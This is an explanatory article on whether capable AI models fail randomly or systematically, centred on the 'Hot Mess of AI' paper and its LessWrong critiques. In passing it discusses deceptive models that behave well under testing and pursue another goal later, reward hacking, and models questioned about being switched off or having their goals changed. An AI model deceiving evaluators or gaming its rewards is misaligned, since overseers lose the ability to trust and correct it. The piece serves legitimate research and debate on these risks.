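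In real tests, difficulty varies between tasks. If all the ShellBench tasks were equally hard for GPT-6 Astra and its attempts were independent, it would pass all three attempts at a task about 24% of the time. It did so twice as often, because its successes were concentrated on particular tasks. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on harder questions, probably because they failed them every time, while other models were less consistent on them.

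Accuracy also limits how inconsistent a model can be. If a model's average accuracy is a, and its attempts at each task are independent, two attempts get different grades on at most 2a(1 − a) of the tasks. That is 32% at an accuracy of 20%, 50% at 50%, 32% at 80% and 2% at 99%. The limit therefore rises as a model improves from 20% to 50% and falls as it improves further. This fits the ShellBench results, where a model of middling accuracy was more erratic than the most and least accurate models. Faghih and colleagues likewise found that models of middling accuracy tend to have the widest gap between the number of questions they answer correctly in at least one wording and the number they answer correctly in every wording.

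A model with 100% accuracy would have perfectly consistent outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but argue that it matters little in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder tests. Even the best model on ShellBench fails more than a third of its attempts, which supports their argument.

None of these experiments made a model more consistent and then measured the effect on its accuracy. Better data and more computation could make one model both more consistent and more accurate than another, even if each still faced a trade-off between the two. Longer reasoning improved both measures in Qwen 3, and a better harness improved both in GPT-6 Astra, but these changes helped the models do the task rather than requiring them to be consistent.

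Mehta came closest to imposing consistency, with a rule that an agent answers only if three runs agree. For GPT-5, this reduced wrong answers from about 20% of all questions to 7%, but it also reduced correct answers from 80% to 49% and tripled the computation. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rule left about a third of the questions unanswered and raised accuracy on the rest by only about one percentage point. These drawbacks come from withholding inconsistent answers, and training a model to answer more consistently could have larger or smaller ones.

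## The dispute over whether capable models fail randomly or systematically

Many failures disappear when a model tries again. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found 515 model-task pairs with both successful and failed runs, and in *ScienceIDE* (2026), 28% of model-task pairs had mixed results within three attempts. Other failures recur, such as the wrong answers that Mehta's agents reached in much the same way each time.

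People who worry about misalignment, in which an AI pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, care whether capable models fail mostly at random or systematically. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this worry usually assumes a superintelligent AI would also be "supercoherent", whereas humans, the smartest animals, are often a "hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, who works at the AI company Anthropic, tried to measure whether AI models are becoming more or less coherent. The paper was strongly criticised on LessWrong, a forum with many discussions of AI risk, and the team revised both the paper and the blog post announcing it.

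### Bias, variance and the share of each

Bias is error that recurs on every run, and variance is error that changes between runs. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, and a model answers 11 half the time and 13 the other half. Its average answer is 12, which is 2 too high, so its squared bias is 4. Each answer is 1 away from the average, so its variance is 1. The two add up to the average squared error, which is (1 + 9)/2, or 5:

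error = bias² + variance

Statisticians usually apply this formula to many retrained copies of a model. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and change the random sampling and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. Their measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

variance share = variance / (bias² + variance)

In the example it is 1/5, or 20%. A model that makes exactly the same mistakes on every run has a share of zero.

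The share doesn't reveal how often a model is wrong or how much its answers vary. Compare two models:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Newer model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The newer model has a fifth of the older model's error and half its variance, so it is more accurate and more consistent. Variance makes up a much larger share of its error, though, because bias fell by a larger proportion than variance did.

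If a model passes a pass-or-fail test on a fraction p of its runs, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the variance share is p. Over many tests, the variance share is the chance that a model which has just failed a test would pass it on another run.

When a model improves from passing a test 10% of the time to passing it 90% of the time, the share of its error on that test due to variance rises from 10% to 90%. But its results are just as consistent as before, because two runs disagree 18% of the time in both cases. This share can fall as a model improves only if its remaining failures are concentrated on tests it nearly always fails.

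### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. These models are well behind today's. The tasks included the multiple-choice tests GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU, as well as SWE-bench, in which a model fixes faults in real software. The researchers also asked the models about topics such as being switched off or having their goals changed. They ran each question at least 30 times.

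The variance share was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average, and on SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions. Models usually reason longer about harder questions, but the pattern also held across runs on the same question. Runs with longer-than-usual reasoning had a much higher variance share than shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same. In one extreme example, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run.

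One commenter on LessWrong thought the main result was trivial, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes. But more mistakes don't necessarily mean that variance accounts for a larger share of the error. If a model fails a task every time, the variance share for that task, graded as pass or fail, is zero. The result is therefore informative, because it shows that these models' failures on long tasks were more often ones that another run might avoid.

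Model size affected the share of error due to variance differently on easy and hard questions. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their variance share fell on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 didn't show the rise on the hardest questions.

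The fall on easy questions may partly reflect errors in the answer key, which the calculation assumes is correct. If a few answers in the key are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer to those questions is scored as having a large bias on them. As the model makes fewer real mistakes, these cases make up more of its measured error.

### Networks that imitate an optimiser

In a controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. The function had four variables and was shaped like a bowl that curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. An ordinary optimiser generated 20,000 paths around the lowest point, always taking steps of the same length. The networks, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to write the next step digit by digit.

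Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. It always output the most probable digit, so sampling added no randomness. Variance here means how widely the end points were scattered, and bias means how far their average was from the true lowest point.

Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up a larger share of their error. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. Part of the difference also arose because the smallest networks lost the correct path and got stuck, which reduced their variance, much as a program that always answers "B" is consistent.

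### Whether the measure captures incoherence

In February 2026, RobertM published the best-known critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He objected that the paper defines "incoherence" technically but draws conclusions that rely on the word's everyday meaning. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Variance makes up more than 99.9% of its error, but the model rarely makes mistakes, so we can't infer from its "incoherence" whether it could carry out a plan. Under the paper's definition, a broken model that gives the same output for every input would count as perfectly coherent.

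Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model. He thought the nearly perfect model would still be in a better position than one whose errors were mostly bias, because any unintended goal it pursued would be less likely to stay the same between copies or over time. That is a reasonable claim about the model's errors, but it doesn't show that the model is incoherent in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't cover how well the model pursues goals when it succeeds.

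Another commenter pointed out that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best strategy. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, so a perfect player would make different moves in identical situations. A measure based on variation between runs could wrongly count this variation as noise.

One of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact. The author also said the study hadn't measured how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single run are related. Research on other kinds of coherence can suggest the opposite. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have more consistent preferences, although models drift away from their usual persona in long conversations. A model could have stable preferences and still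 make scattered mistakes in physics.

### Whether the authors overstated their results

The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM replied that in most experiments larger models were less incoherent or size made no difference. With Gemma 3, for example, the variance share fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. He first made a stronger claim, but softened it after another commenter showed that some results were unclear.

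Sohl-Dickstein answered that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets. In two of the three settings in the paper's summary of this question, more intelligent systems were clearly more incoherent. These were the experiment with the imitated optimiser and a survey from his 2023 post, in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

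The survey records opinions and the optimiser experiment measures differences between starting points, so neither shows how a larger language model behaves when run repeatedly on the same question. The third setting does measure repeated runs, and there the effect of size was mixed. Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious summary, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, fits the evidence better than the sentence in the abstract.

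The critics objected most to the paper's inferences about future AI. The paper suggests that advanced systems will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a misaligned goal. It therefore recommends more research on badly chosen training goals and on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

RobertM argued that the experiments can't support this prediction. The small networks in the optimiser experiment had a large bias because they lacked ability, and nothing suggests that they were pursuing a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends measured in small systems often continue in large ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. This defence would be stronger if the trend in the small networks also appeared clearly in language models.

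They also disagreed about deceptive models, which would behave well during tests and pursue another goal later. RobertM complained that the paper practically assumes they won't occur. Sohl-Dickstein said they fit the framework, because a deceptive model would consistently produce the same unwanted outcome, which counts as bias. That is true once the model acts on its hidden goal, but until then its test errors could be few and scattered, so a high share of variance in those errors wouldn't rule out deception.

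The paper's theoretical argument also gives the prediction only weak support. Hägele and colleagues note that, of all the systems that could generate text or take actions, only a tiny fraction act as optimisers of a fixed goal. RobertM quoted a reply, written by Claude, that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, yet training reliably produces those. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, since any such property takes work to achieve. But then we can't infer from the argument which property training will achieve first.

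### What the authors changed

Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said the authors had written much more hastily than the paper. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues refer to incoherence "in errors" and call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence". They replaced a claim that the findings shift the priorities of alignment research with a narrower one about reward hacking. They also added that their method needs tasks with a well-defined correct result, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals.

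*The Hot Mess of AI* also changed. In the abstract listed by the ICLR conference, models become more incoherent as they reason for longer. The revised abstract applies this claim to the models' failures instead. It keeps the prediction about industrial accidents and the sentence about larger models in several settings.

### Other explanations for the effect of longer reasoning

The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions could produce even the paper's most reliable finding, which then wouldn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. A question may have a short plausible argument for only one of its answer options, but longer plausible arguments for several. Runs with long reasoning would then disagree more often whichever model answered, and comparing runs on the same question wouldn't remove the effect.

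One of the paper's own results fits this explanation. When Hägele and colleagues set the models to reason for longer, accuracy rose and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused the scattered errors, that share should have risen. Unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that a run has got into difficulty.

Another critic on LessWrong argued that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent might lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier. It might never look up a fact that would have warned it of a danger. Or it might understand the situation and still choose badly because training gave it the wrong values. The critic expected the first cause to explain most of the paper's results, and proposed testing this by repeating the forgotten instruction just before the decision to see whether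 the agent still fails.

That was only a proposal, but the objection is sound. The variance share shows whether outcomes differ between runs, but not why. Repeating instructions might prevent the first kind of failure but do nothing about the third.

### Capability and consistency

In these models, failures on long tasks varied more between runs, and greater size didn't reliably change that. This is useful to anyone deciding whether to rerun a failed task. It doesn't show that capable models are less consistent overall, because the variance share doesn't measure how often they fail. The larger networks in the optimiser experiment had a higher variance share, but their end points were closer both to the target and to each other.

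The paper also does not show that making a model more consistent reduces its capability, because it mostly compares models and runs without changing them. It comes closest to making a model more consistent in a test where Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. For the newer model in the table above, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 1 to 0.25 and the total error from 2 to 1.25.

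Averaging several attempts, like averaging several networks, reduced both inconsistency and error but took several times as much computation. The method works for answering questions but is often impractical for agents, because some of their actions, such as deleting a file, may be impossible to undo.
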